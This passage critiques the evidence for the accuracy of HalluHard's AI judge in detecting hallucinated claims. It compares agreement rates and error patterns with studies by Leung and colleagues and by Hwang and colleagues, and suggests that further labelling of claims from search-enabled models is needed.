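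An agreement rate near 90% can hide a serious bias in one direction, which is the study's most useful lesson for HalluHard. The study's error rates don't carry over to HalluHard. If HalluHard's judge wrongly flagged a third of supported claims, no model could have a measured hallucination rate below 33%, but Claude Opus 4.5 with search had 29.6% on research questions and 29.2% on medical ones. HalluHard's judge also gets different instructions and has to find the source itself, whereas Leung and colleagues gave their judges the page. GPT-5-mini may have had an advantage in their study because it was one of the six models that produced the initial labels.

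The study also supports the concern about consensus labels. On the 115 pairs where the six labelling models disagreed about factual support, each model matched the person's final decision only 43% to 67% of the time. If HalluHard's annotators left similar cases out of their consensus, the judge's 87.9% is weak evidence of how it handles them.

Hwang and colleagues' 69% can't be applied directly to HalluHard either, because their judge is a different model and reads excerpts instead of searching for documents. Their claims are a closer match, though, because the mistakes came from AI systems writing real reports, as in HalluHard, while Leung and colleagues inserted most of theirs on purpose. A judge may easily spot a changed date but accept a plausible overstatement. That could explain why judges looked lenient in one study and strict in the other, although the studies also used different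 models and instructions.

HalluHard's judge made this kind of lenient mistake on the *Zatarain's* ruling. Models with web search rarely cite sources that don't exist, so more of their remaining errors may be overstatements of real sources. The judge's success at catching GPT-5-nano's errors is therefore weak evidence that it catches those of the top-ranked models. To find out how often it misses them, people would need to label several hundred claims from models with search, including many that the judge accepted.
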